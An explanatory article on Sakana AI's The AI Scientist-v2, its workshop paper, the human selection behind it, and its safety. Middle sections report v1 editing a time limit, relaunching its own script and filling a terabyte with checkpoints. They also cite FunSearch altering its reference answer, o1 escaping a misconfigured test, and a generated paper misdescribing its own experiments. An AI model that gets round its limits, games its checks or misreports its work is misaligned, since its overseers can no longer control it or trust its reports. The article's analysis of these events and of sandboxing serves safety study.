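# The AI Scientist-v2 and the safety of automating AI research

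## What did The AI Scientist-v2 do, and how much of it without people?

The AI Scientist-v2 is a system that takes a broad machine learning topic and produces a finished scientific paper on it, including the idea, code, experiments, figures and text. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, built it with partners at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Canada and the University of Oxford. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) described it in an April preprint. The system combines language models that other companies had already released, and no new model of its own. It runs them as agents, meaning that a model acts in steps, uses tools such as a code interpreter, and receives the results before its next step.

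The AI Scientist-v2 became known for a paper it generated, which in 2025 received scores above the acceptance line from human reviewers at a workshop. A workshop is a side event of a conference, with its own peer review and a lower bar than the main programme. Its developers call this the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review. Because the system automates AI research, the result is now cited in arguments about whether AI will speed up its own development, and about what happens to science when papers become cheap to produce. How much the result can support in these arguments depends on what the system did by itself.

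An earlier version, The AI Scientist-v1 of August 2024, needed people to write working starting code for each topic, which it then changed one experiment at a time. The second version writes its own starting code and tries many variants in parallel. Yutaro Yamada of Sakana AI, who co-led the project and shares first authorship with Robert Tjarko Lange and Cong Lu, coded the core of both changes. He also helped pick the generated papers that went to the workshop and wrote detailed analyses of their faults, so the people who built the system, selected its papers and audited them overlapped. The team published the code and the annotated manuscripts, so others can check the work.

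### From a topic to a paper

A run starts from a short description of a topic, which the authors took from the workshop's website for their workshop submissions. Before any code exists, a language model drafts proposals at the level of a grant application. It can search Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and is prompted to do so at least once before finalizing a proposal. The model revises the proposal over several rounds using the search results. The final proposal is a structured record with a hypothesis, related work, planned experiments and a list of risks.

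A managing agent then takes the idea through four stages. The goal of stage one is only a minimal prototype that runs. Stage two tunes settings such as the learning rate, and ends once training has stabilised and the code has run on at least two datasets. Stage three carries out the research plan. Stage four consists of ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributed. The last two stages end when their computing budget runs out.

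Inside each stage the system runs a tree search, in which it tries several versions of an experiment, keeps the promising ones and branches further from them. Each node is one attempt and contains a plan, a script and the outcome of running it. A model writes the plan and the Python code, and the interpreter runs the code immediately. This arrangement led to several incidents with the first version in 2024. If the code crashes, the system stores the error message and labels the node "buggy". If the code finishes, the system plots the results, and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) checks the plots. If it finds a missing legend or a misleading chart, the system also labels the node buggy.

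The system then picks several nodes at a time and creates a child node from each by writing a new script based on the old one. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it using the stored error. Otherwise it picks a working node to improve, and a language model ranks the candidates by their metrics, the course of training and the quality of the plots. For the workshop papers, the researchers set the probability of repair to 1 and the maximum debugging depth to three, so the system worked on buggy nodes first whenever any were still eligible for repair. The first stage was limited to 21 nodes and each of the others to 12, and each node could run for at most an hour. When a stage ends, a model chooses the best node as the root of the next stage's tree, and the system reruns the chosen experiment with different random seeds to get averages and error ranges.

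The system writes the paper last. A script gathers the results into final figures, and a model writes the whole paper in one pass. A reasoning model then revises the draft based on formatting errors, the page limit, and the vision-language model's comments on whether each figure matches its caption and the text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the experiment code. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the feedback and the summaries, and the authors name OpenAI's o1 as an example of the reasoning models used for revision. All three models date from 2024. A paper took from several hours up to the 15-hour limit the authors had set.

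Almost every judgement of quality in this loop comes from another language model, and the only objective check is whether the code crashes. This affected one of the workshop papers, which was about detecting crop pests. The system wrote code to train a single model on three datasets together, as the research plan required, but the code failed. The search settled on a simpler script that ran without errors but trained a separate model on each dataset. The finished paper still described the results as "multi-dataset training".

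### The workshop test

The venue was "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading conferences in machine learning. The workshop welcomes negative results and accounts of deep learning falling short in practice. Its organisers and ICLR's leadership consented to the experiment. Because the reviewers were human participants, the authors also got approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board. Reviewers knew in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them. The authors had agreed beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had settled its rules for such papers.

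Three generated papers were among 43 submissions. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45%. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the authors had not withdrawn it, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the later account of the work in *Nature*.

The workshop rejected the other two papers. The one on label noise, meaning wrong labels in training data, got a 3 in each of its two printed reviews, and one reviewer took it for an unfinished draft. The pest paper got 3, 7 and 4, a spread which suggests that a few workshop reviews measure quality only roughly. The same uncertainty applies to the accepted paper, since one of its 6s came from a reviewer who chose a confidence of 2 out of 5, the option for people who have quite likely missed central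 parts of the paper.

The workshop had a real but low bar for acceptance. It accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference that year. Sakana AI says the paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored submissions, which puts it near the middle. The workshop's theme probably also helped. Many automatically generated hypotheses will fail when tested, and the organisers had asked for such negative results, which are hard to publish at most venues.

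### What people chose

No human edited the code, results, figures or text of the submitted manuscripts, but people chose among the system's outputs more than once. Yamada and colleagues report in the preprint that the system first produced about twenty ideas on core machine learning. They then changed the prompt to steer it towards applied fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked three of these roughly forty ideas and ran each through the full system several times with different random seeds. They then read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

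The supplement to the Nature paper gives a larger funnel:

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 |
| Label noise | 25 (same pool) | 6 | 7 | 3, 3 (printed reviews) |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 |

The two counts of ideas, about forty and 161, do not match. The later count means that a considerably smaller share of the ideas was selected, especially for the applied paper.

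The authors filtered for ideas that suited the workshop and were feasible for current models, code that ran and faithfully tested the hypothesis, and manuscripts that looked clean. Checking that code tests a hypothesis requires an expert to read it. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, a talk at the same workshop, Yamada conceded that verifying the system's output takes a lot of time. The filter was not very strict, either. Both rejected papers still had question marks where citations belonged, and the label-noise paper printed some of its figures twice.

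People also supplied the data for one paper, because the system could not fetch the pest images by itself. The researchers downloaded them from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, and cut the collection to a tenth of its size to save time. The claim that everything after the choice of topic ran without human intervention is therefore too strong for that paper. It is more accurate for the accepted paper, whose code generated its own data.

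Yamada and colleagues argue that all this was selection, not editing. They compare it to a professor deciding which of many students' papers is ready to send out. They add that the system would have produced each chosen paper without human selection, but along with many weaker ones and at a higher total cost. They are right about authorship, but telling a sound result from an unsound one is part of doing research, and people did much of that here. In the Nature paper, they list this kind of judgement, or "taste", among the things the system lacks.

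The selection matters most for anyone who wants a success rate. The AI Scientist-v2 paper says openly that the experiment tested whether at least one paper could be accepted, not how often that would happen. One acceptance in three attempts fits almost any underlying rate, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. At the lower limit, one or more acceptances in three would occur only 2.5% of the time (solving 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.008). At the upper limit, one or none would be equally rare. Even this interval applies only to papers that people had already picked as the best of their batch. One acceptance among all 37 write-ups is 2.7%, but nobody sent the other 34 to reviewers, so 2.7% is the minimum share of the batch that would have passed, not an estimate of that share.

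### Inside the accepted paper

The accepted paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", tests whether a network gets better at combining familiar pieces in new ways if training penalises abrupt changes in its internal state from one step of the input to the next. The training objective is L_total = L_main + λ·L_comp, where L_main is the ordinary prediction error, L_comp is the average squared difference between the network's internal vectors at successive steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network was an LSTM, an older design for processing sequences, and the task was simple arithmetic such as 3+4. Raising λ shrank the penalty term, but test accuracy, about 84% without the penalty, did not improve and sometimes fell. The original proposal had listed two standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, as well as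 machine translation and semantic parsing, but the paper included none of these.

The researchers annotated the manuscript, checked its code, and found several errors. The manuscript describes the penalty as acting on the LSTM's hidden states, but in the code it acts on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each character before the LSTM processes anything. The penalty therefore only pulls the vectors for digits and operators closer together. A variant with an attention mechanism reached 100% test accuracy, far above the plain LSTM, but the manuscript described the two as similar. When the researchers repeated that comparison with numbers from 10 to 19, accuracy dropped to 56% for the attention variant and to zero for the plain LSTM. The manuscript also credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors.

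The worst fault is that the test set overlapped heavily with the training set, although the generated text describes its 200 expressions as "not seen during training". The authors regenerated the data ten times and found that on average about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The code they printed suggests the overlap was larger. It draws two digits from 1 to 9 and one of two operators, so there are only 81 × 2 = 162 possible expressions, and 1,000 random training draws will cover all but a fraction of a percent of them. Nearly every test item would then be a repeat. Counting each distinct shared expression once and dividing by 200 gives 57%, which may be how the authors got their figure. That set-up left almost no unseen combinations to test, although the study was about how networks handle them. Neither of the two reviews that the authors had permission to print mentions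 the problem.

The authors still considered the paper technically sound, which seems generous for a generalisation study with that test set. They gave it 5 out of 10 by workshop standards, a borderline accept, and 4 by conference standards, a borderline reject. The other two papers got 3 and 2. They thought none of the three met the standard of a main conference, and only one, the paper the reviewers had favoured, was good enough for the workshop.

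The Nature paper, published in March 2026, reports both versions and adds runs with newer models, whose papers scored higher with the Automated Reviewer, the authors' own grading system. Sakana AI followed with a successor in October 2026, which *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents as a way of coordinating coding agents with or without human steering. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted a paper made with this successor, but people had steered, edited and checked it. The 2025 workshop paper is therefore the only fully generated paper in Sakana AI's comparison of the three systems to have passed human review.

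## What went wrong when the system ran its own code?

The reported incidents all come from The AI Scientist-v1, the 2024 version, which started from code written by people. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced the system, covers them in a single paragraph.

In that version, each experiment was a Python script called experiment.py. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model, edited the script, and a separate program ran it. When a run crashed or exceeded its two-hour limit, the error went back to Aider, which had up to four attempts to fix the code. The edits were mostly small. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system on their own 255-line script in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Aider added about 8% more text in the first round and much less in each later one.

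Small edits to the experiment script caused trouble. In one run, the system added a command that started the same script again. Each new copy contained the same command, so the number of Python processes kept growing until a person stepped in. In another run, the system changed the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training, after every update step, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. Training often takes thousands of steps, so even modest checkpoints add up. For example, 10,000 checkpoints of 100 megabytes each take up a terabyte.

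When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster, in one case from two hours to four. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which are written by other people and run with the same permissions as the script that imports them.

### What the safeguards would have stopped

Lu and colleagues admitted that their code had "minimal direct sandboxing". A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach, use or change. They advised anyone running the system to use containers, allow internet access only to Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and limit storage. These measures guard against some of the four incidents better than others.

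A container gives a program its own file system and hides most of the machine from it. Using one would have protected the researchers' other files, and shutting it down would have ended all the runaway copies at once. It would not have kept the copies from multiplying, because a container does not normally cap the number of processes unless someone sets a limit. The authors do not list a process limit, although that is the measure that would have stopped the relaunching script early.

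A storage quota would have stopped the script from saving checkpoints long before they reached a terabyte, because saves fail once the quota is used up. A container without a quota would have helped little, since containers usually write to the same physical disk as everything else.

Restricting internet access would have stopped the system from downloading new libraries during a run and stopped imported libraries from sending data elsewhere. Libraries already installed would still have worked.

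None of these measures protects a time limit. If the timer runs in a program that the experiment script cannot change, editing the script will not extend the limit. Chris Lu, the preprint's first author, told the technology news site The Stack that the attempts to extend the limit were unsuccessful.

Other groups have since built systems that fill some of these gaps. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), each experiment runs in a fresh container without administrator rights, with 8 gigabytes of memory and, by default, five to ten minutes to run. The system allows internet access while it installs libraries and fetches data, then cuts the connection before the experiment starts. It also scans the code beforehand and rejects unapproved libraries and commands that start other programs, including the kind of call that relaunched the script in 2024. Such a scan catches careless code better than deliberate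 evasion, so the container and the network cutoff still matter.

The coding agent in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) can set its own time limit up to a fixed ceiling, which gives it a legitimate way to get more time. The system also looks for warning signs in every library the agent requests, such as a name that slightly misspells that of a well-known library.

### Did the system bypass a constraint?

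Lu and colleagues called the edits to the time limit creative, but also described them as "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints" and said they might have implications for AI safety. Sakana AI used stronger wording in its 2024 announcement, writing that the system occasionally tries to increase its chance of success by "modifying and launching its own execution script". The evidence supports little of what this wording implies, which is that the system had a goal, encountered a rule and rewrote the program that enforced it.

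Jimmy Koppel, who analysed the system in 2024, objected that Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so a model that receives a time-out error will naturally remove the time-out. He imagined the model replying, "The error is that it timed out? Certainly, I'll remove the timeout". Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* and agrees that the system was not really trying to get more resources.

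Chris Lu's account fits this explanation. He told The Stack that the system "wasn't aware of the constraints", because the team had never mentioned the two-hour limit in its prompts. The model got the limit from an error message, which stated only that the run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and didn't identify the limit as a rule the model had to respect.

The system may have edited only the experiment script, which the researchers had assigned it to edit, and not the program that supervised it. A commenter compared Sakana AI's screenshots with the released code and noticed that the timing lines in them resemble those in the experiment templates and look nothing like the timer in the supervising program. If the commenter is right, the phrase "its own execution script" is misleading. Some doubt remains, because the screenshots match none of the released logs and may show an earlier version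 of the code.

The relaunching script may also have an ordinary explanation. According to the prompt, the experiment command would run after each change, and the change had to use that command's format. A model could easily take this as an instruction to put the command into the script. Its note on the edit was that this would start the next experiment automatically. Lu instead counted the relaunching among the ways the system tried to get around the time limit. The note fits a misread prompt better, although a model's stated reason is not always a reliable guide to why it did something. Koppel's argument does not cover the checkpoints, since no error prompted them, but they look like ordinary wasteful code.

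The same habit of fixing whatever stopped the script was useful elsewhere. The researchers had forgotten to create an output folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the system caught the error and fixed it. The model treated the missing folder and the time limit as the same kind of problem because it received only error messages, and nobody had told it that the folder was missing by mistake while the limit was deliberate.

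The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the system sought time or resources for itself. Whatever their cause, they are better evidence that a limit needs something outside the system to enforce it. Security specialists who spoke to The Stack mostly saw it this way. Peter Garraghan of Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard said the risks were the same as for any system with extensive privileges. Andrew Bolster of Synopsys, a software company, recommended the same precautions as for any untrusted software.

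There are clearer cases of a program interfering with its own test. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI systems. One concerns FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical results by writing programs. According to Alex Novikov, who worked on it, FunSearch found where the reference answer used for checking was stored in memory, and altered that memory to make the answer easier to reach. Nobody has shown that The AI Scientist-v1 did anything like this.

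Alexander compares the AI Scientist with o1, a model that OpenAI tested on hacking before its release. The testers asked o1 to retrieve a protected file, but a mistake in the set-up had made the file inaccessible. The model got into a misconfigured part of the test system that should have been out of reach and created a new environment with the files it needed. OpenAI called this benign but saw elements of power-seeking in it.

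Alexander is not alarmed by the o1 case either, since the testers had asked for hacking and left an easy way in. He is interested in how often this happens. In 2010, he writes, people would have named a few obvious signs of a dangerous AI, such as lying to users to achieve its goals or editing its own code to gain power. AI systems have now done all of these in some form, and each time the details made the event seem boring. He sees the same pattern in tests of intelligence such as chess, which people no longer counted as tests once a machine passed them.

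He concludes that nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it. He does not think this reaction is clearly wrong, but it makes a red line hard to draw. Koppel's explanation of why a model removed a time limit is a good reason to doubt that it meant harm, but gives no assurance that the next limit it removes will be equally unimportant. A workable red line would probably have to be based on an effect that people can check, such as a program changing files outside its own folder, rather than on motives.

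### Safety in the later versions

A 2026 retelling by Dharna and colleagues makes the incidents sound more serious than the original report did. They call their account "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints" and write that the system ran in a "controlled sandbox environment" and sometimes targeted the sandbox itself. Two years earlier, the developers had described minimal sandboxing and recommended a strict sandbox to others. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, and Lu supplied new details for the second.

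The two descriptions could both be true if the team ran the system on separate machines and "minimal" referred only to protections in the code. Even so, a sandbox that let a script fill nearly a terabyte did not control much. The 2024 wording deserves more weight because it is closer to the events. Without a real sandbox, the system had few restrictions to break out of. In the same retelling, the developers say that such attempts are "easy to spot and patch" at current capabilities, and ask how oversight could keep up with a more devious agent.

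The AI Scientist-v2 needed isolation more than the first version did, because it writes whole scripts and runs several at once. It also downloads datasets from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so the earlier advice to block everything except Semantic Scholar no longer works without changes. Cutting the connection after the downloads, as *AutoResearchClaw* does, would suit it better. The second version also still repairs its code from error messages, the process that led to the 2024 time-limit edits.

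Yamada and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2025 preprint that they discuss AI safety, but their section on limitations and ethics covers other topics: permission for the workshop test, disclosure of AI-generated papers, and the danger that people will use such systems to game peer review or pad their CVs. The appendices contain settings, prompts, and the generated papers with their reviews. The researchers give limits on time and the number of attempts for running code, but no advice on sandboxing. They mention no new incidents when discussing the system's faults, which is only mildly reassuring because they do not describe looking for any. The project's code repository does include a warning to run the system in a controlled environment, such as a container.

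In the main text of the Nature paper, Yamada and colleagues list dangerous experiments among the risks of automated research. In one sentence, they also call for more work on keeping open-ended exploration safe and in line with human values.

Lange and colleagues went further with The Agentic Scientist, the October 2026 successor, which made isolation part of the design. Its parallel workers run their research cycles in containers, and each has a separate workspace. The agent that tests an idea has a fixed budget of evaluations. Under the protocol, the agent that proposes ideas may read earlier results but may not run experiments or change the candidate programs. Another agent audits the finished paper using a read-only copy of the files.

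These measures also improve the science by keeping one agent from corrupting another's evidence, and the paper presents them mainly as a way to make results reliable. They do not ensure that other people will run the system safely. One of its checks applies only "in containerized runs", which suggests that users can also run it without containers.

Isolation matters more as models become more capable. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access switched on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project outside the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

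## Could such systems flood the literature or do dangerous research?

A container limits what an experiment script can do to the machine it runs on. It doesn't stop the user from sending the finished paper to any journal, conference or preprint server, where somebody has to read it.

Lu and colleagues estimate that papers written by The AI Scientist-v1 cost about $10 to $15 each, mostly in language model fees. They produced hundreds of papers in about a week, largely on one machine with eight graphics processors. Three runs with DeepSeek Coder, a model whose parameters anyone can download, cost about $10 each and yielded 90 papers in total, or roughly 33 cents per paper. Those papers often lacked sections or results, but the team's own grading system scored them only about half a point lower, out of ten, than papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

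The second version costs more. An online guide, *AI Scientist-v2*, gives $15 to $20 for one run of the experiments and about $5 for the write-up. At those prices, the 30 experiment attempts and 37 write-ups that led to the three workshop submissions would have cost around $635 to $785. Someone who only wants a longer publication list can submit all 37 rather than select three as the researchers did, leaving reviewers to sort them.

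Lu and colleagues warned in 2024 that automated submissions could overwhelm peer review and weaken quality control. In the Nature paper, Yamada and colleagues add the risks of inflated research credentials, lost jobs for scientists, and the reuse of other people's ideas without credit. Uncredited reuse can happen even when the user is honest, because the system searches Semantic Scholar for similar work and can present an earlier paper's idea as new if the search misses that paper. In the first version, the model that proposed an idea also judged whether it was new.

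### Remedies that depend on honesty

The developers' main remedy is labelling. Lu and colleagues want a clear mark on every paper or review that AI has substantially written. Sakana AI watermarks all its generated papers and recommends that others do the same. The company also wants the scientific community to agree on norms for AI-generated research.

Even an honest author may hesitate to label a paper as AI-generated, because the label could bias reviewers. For this reason, Yamada and colleagues favour transparency in their 2025 preprint but leave open whether reviewers should judge a paper on its merits before learning its origin.

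The system writes its papers in LaTeX, an editable text format, so a label won't stop a dishonest user, who can delete any visible mark before submitting.

A licence could in principle require users to disclose AI authorship rather than just request it, but accounts of the licence conflict. The Nature paper lists both versions of the code under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets no conditions on how people use a program's output. The online guide names a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License" for the second version. Skila AI, a directory of software projects, describes a requirement to disclose AI authorship in any generated paper, with mandatory wording in the repository. If that is right, Sakana AI could take action against a user who hid a paper's origin, but it would first have to discover that the paper came from its code. The requirement would not cover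 papers the user generated with another system.

### What preprint servers have tried

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, have started to use limits that also work on dishonest authors. The largest, arXiv, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send it at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active at a time. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that the time it took to write a paper used to limit how many each person submitted, and moderators only had to restrain the few who submitted far more. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

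Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

Neither Boboris nor Gault (2026), who covered the cap for the news site 404 Media, links the rise to The AI Scientist. Researchers use language models to analyse data, write code and design experiments, and anyone with a chatbot can draft a paper without Sakana AI's software. arXiv allows AI as a tool if authors disclose it. It objects to "thin papers of narrow scope", several papers cut from one study, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators'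 time. Other people's papers can then wait days or weeks. A system that turns each small idea into its own manuscript would suit such authors.

The cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total is an imperfect measure because a cap could stop the most prolific submitters while submissions from everyone else kept growing.

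The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out an obvious way around the limit: it applies only to the person submitting, so the authors in a large collaboration can take turns. A group of cheats could do the same. An earlier rule makes this harder. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from someone already in the system, where an academic email address used to be enough.

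In May 2026, arXiv also announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI-generated work. A ban only deters people who expect to be caught, and catching them takes time that moderators are already short of. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes a critic who shares this worry about scale.

SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, refused most papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, partly to reduce its moderators' workload, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

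Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, and a researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may have more than two sound results in a month. She has a point, since the cap applies to papers regardless of their quality. But judging quality takes expert time, unless a machine can do it.

### Could automated review absorb the load?

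The obvious candidate is the Automated Reviewer that graded the system's papers. Lu and colleagues put the cost of a review by the 2024 version at 25 to 50 cents. The version in the Nature paper uses o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A model then fills the role of a conference's area chair, weighing the reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper.

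Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with the real ones for 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024. Their headline measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good papers accepted + share of bad papers rejected)

"Good" here means only that the conference accepted the paper. The Automated Reviewer scored ½ × (0.83 + 0.55) = 0.69, and human reviewers scored ½ × (0.48 + 0.83), or about 0.66. This average supports Sakana AI's conclusion that the system "matches human performance", but the system accepts more bad papers than humans do and rejects fewer good ones. It accepted 45% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for humans, and rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted, compared with 52% for humans.

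For a conference that receives 1,000 papers, 300 of them worth accepting, those rates give the following results:

| Reviewer | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 249 | 315 | 44% |
| Human reviewers | 144 | 119 | 55% |

The machine finds more of the good papers, but more than half of what it accepts is bad. On papers from 2025, too recent to be in the model's training data, it wrongly accepted 52%, which would add another 49 bad papers in this example. On the older papers, it got 65% of all decisions right, the same as if it had rejected every paper.

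The comparison is loose, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge, because the human figures come from a different set of papers. Those figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. A human "error" there is a disagreement between the two committees, and the second committee may have been wrong. Lu and colleagues also noted that the 2024 version of the reviewer may have had an advantage, because it read accepted papers in their final, polished form and rejected ones as first submitted.

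Replacing human reviewers with this system would be a poor defence against a flood, because it lets many bad papers in. It looks more useful as a first filter. In the example, it would pass 564 of the 1,000 papers on to people and reject 51 good ones. If the extra papers in a flood were all bad, 45% of them would still get through, so submissions could roughly double, to about 1,970, before people had 1,000 papers to review again. arXiv as a whole has already doubled in two years, and Avasthi puts the growth of its AI category at more than sixfold.

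This calculation assumes that the error rates would be the same for generated papers. In 2024 the filter would have done better than the calculation suggests, because the first version's papers averaged between 2 and about 4 out of ten and the reviewer's threshold for acceptance was 6. Yamada and colleagues write that with recent models the average generated paper approaches the borderline for a workshop, again by the Automated Reviewer's scores. The reviewer's code is also public, so a submitter could run it cheaply and keep revising or discarding papers until one passed. Any venue that used the same reviewer would then receive papers already selected to pass it.

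Lu and colleagues warned that if reviewers widely used the automated review tool, it could lower the quality of reviews and introduce biases. When they studied one generated paper closely, they found that spotting its real faults took some knowledge of the field and that the automated review only partly caught them.

### Dangerous research

A tool built for useful research can also serve harmful research, a problem known as dual use. Lu and colleagues mention deliberate unethical use, but in their two concrete scenarios the user means no harm. In one, a user asks the system for new and interesting biological materials and gives it access to a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments ordered remotely. The system could then create a dangerous virus or poison before anyone stepped in. In the other, a user asks for new, interesting software and the system produces malware.

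Both scenarios depend on a goal that rewards novelty but not safety. The first version rated its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, but not for possible harm. The Automated Reviewer's form has a field for ethical concerns, but the reviewer completes it only after the experiments are over. Lu and colleagues concluded that the field must immediately prioritise learning how to make such systems explore safely.

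Yamada and colleagues left these scenarios out of the main text of the Nature paper, which ends a list of risks with "unethical or dangerous experiments." They do say that the system conducts only computational experiments. This limit addresses the biological scenario but not the malware one, because writing malware is entirely computational. A sandbox helps against malware created by accident, but it does little against a user who wants the malware, since that user controls the sandbox.

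Even for biology, the limit comes more from how the developers set up the system than from the method itself. Yamada and colleagues expect the same approach to work in any field where a machine can run the experiments and return the data, and they point to rapid progress in automated chemistry. They add that people could run the experiments instead. A user with laboratory skills could therefore carry out the system's experiments without robots.

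No published experiment with the system tests either scenario. Its papers are about small machine learning problems, and it often failed to carry out its own plans, so they are weak evidence that it could have done dangerous research. But most of those failures came from models released in 2024 and 2025. The second version lets users swap in a different model at each stage, and newer models may not fail in the same ways.

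### Was it right to release the code?

Lu and colleagues released the first version mainly to show what was already possible and to suggest what was coming. Yamada and colleagues wanted AI's role in science to be discussed openly. Sakana AI adds that the public needs to know that AI-generated papers exist and sometimes match human work.

Openness has already been useful. It let outsiders compare the company's account of the time-limit edits with the code, and it let a separate group test the first version on its own experiment. It also lets readers trace the overlap between the accepted paper's training and test data.

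The case against releasing the code is that nobody can take it back, and that anyone running it can ignore its safeguards. A company that serves a model over the internet can still refuse a request or close an account. Downloadable models remove that check. Lu and colleagues tried two of them, from DeepSeek and Meta, and both gave worse results in 2024, but they hoped to move to open models in future.

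Keeping the code private would probably have done little to reduce the risk. Yamada and colleagues list several similar systems from around the same time, including AI-Researcher and Agent Laboratory, and most of these systems' ability comes from the language models they all rely on. For software that runs machine learning experiments, the scrutiny that public code allows seems worth the added risk.

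That judgement would not apply to a version that came already connected to a biological laboratory. A bad experiment there could injure people, which is a more serious harm than wasting a reviewer's time with a bad machine learning paper. The laboratory's operator could also refuse a dangerous order, so it is better to control access to the laboratory than to rely on the terms of a software licence.

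## Is the system evidence that AI will speed up its own development?

The AI Scientist-v2 comes up in arguments about recursive self-improvement because it automates machine learning research, the kind of work that produced it. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. The argument holds only if AI can carry out a research project, the results improve AI systems, and the better systems improve research enough for the gains to compound. The workshop paper is partial evidence that AI can carry out a project and very weak evidence that the results improve AI, and it has no bearing on whether the gains compound.

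Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that automated AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They cite the Nature paper on the AI Scientist as an "early proof of concept", and note in a footnote that workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences. They base their timeline on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rather than on the AI Scientist. METR reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete projects that take experts several months. Jeff Clune, a senior author of the AI Scientist papers, is among the signatories, so the citation is not an outside endorsement.

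Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, discuss the second version by name and infer much less from it. They point out that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. This objection hardly applies to Yamada's team, which disclosed its rejections and the number of drafts it discarded. Their other objection, that peer review is inconsistent, does apply. The NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

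### Can AI carry out a research project?

Beel and colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v1 on a task of their own, making recommendation algorithms use less energy. They supplied two example ideas and the system added ten. It labelled all twelve as novel, although several were established techniques. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

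Some experiments ran without testing what they were meant to test. One was meant to compare four settings of a validation method, but the code used the same setting throughout. One paper presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up. Beel and colleagues compare the output to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that experts who had read the first version's papers called them trivial and poorly reasoned.

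The seven papers cost $42 in model fees and took about 25 hours of human work, or roughly 3.5 hours each. Beel and colleagues estimate that a person would need 10 to 40 hours for work of similar quality, depending on experience, which makes the system 3 to 11 times faster. That comparison counts every paper, whether or not its findings are correct. Dividing the 25 hours by the three papers without wrong or invented numbers gives about 8 hours each, not far below the 10 they estimate for a fast, experienced researcher.

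The test was small. It used one dataset, one topic and one 2024 model, GPT-4o, and a third-year undergraduate did the set-up. Its failure rate also doesn't apply to the second version, which writes its own starting code and so doesn't need the template that took 15 hours to prepare. Beel and colleagues expect the faults, which they call technical hurdles, to disappear, and they describe automated research as a prerequisite for superintelligence.

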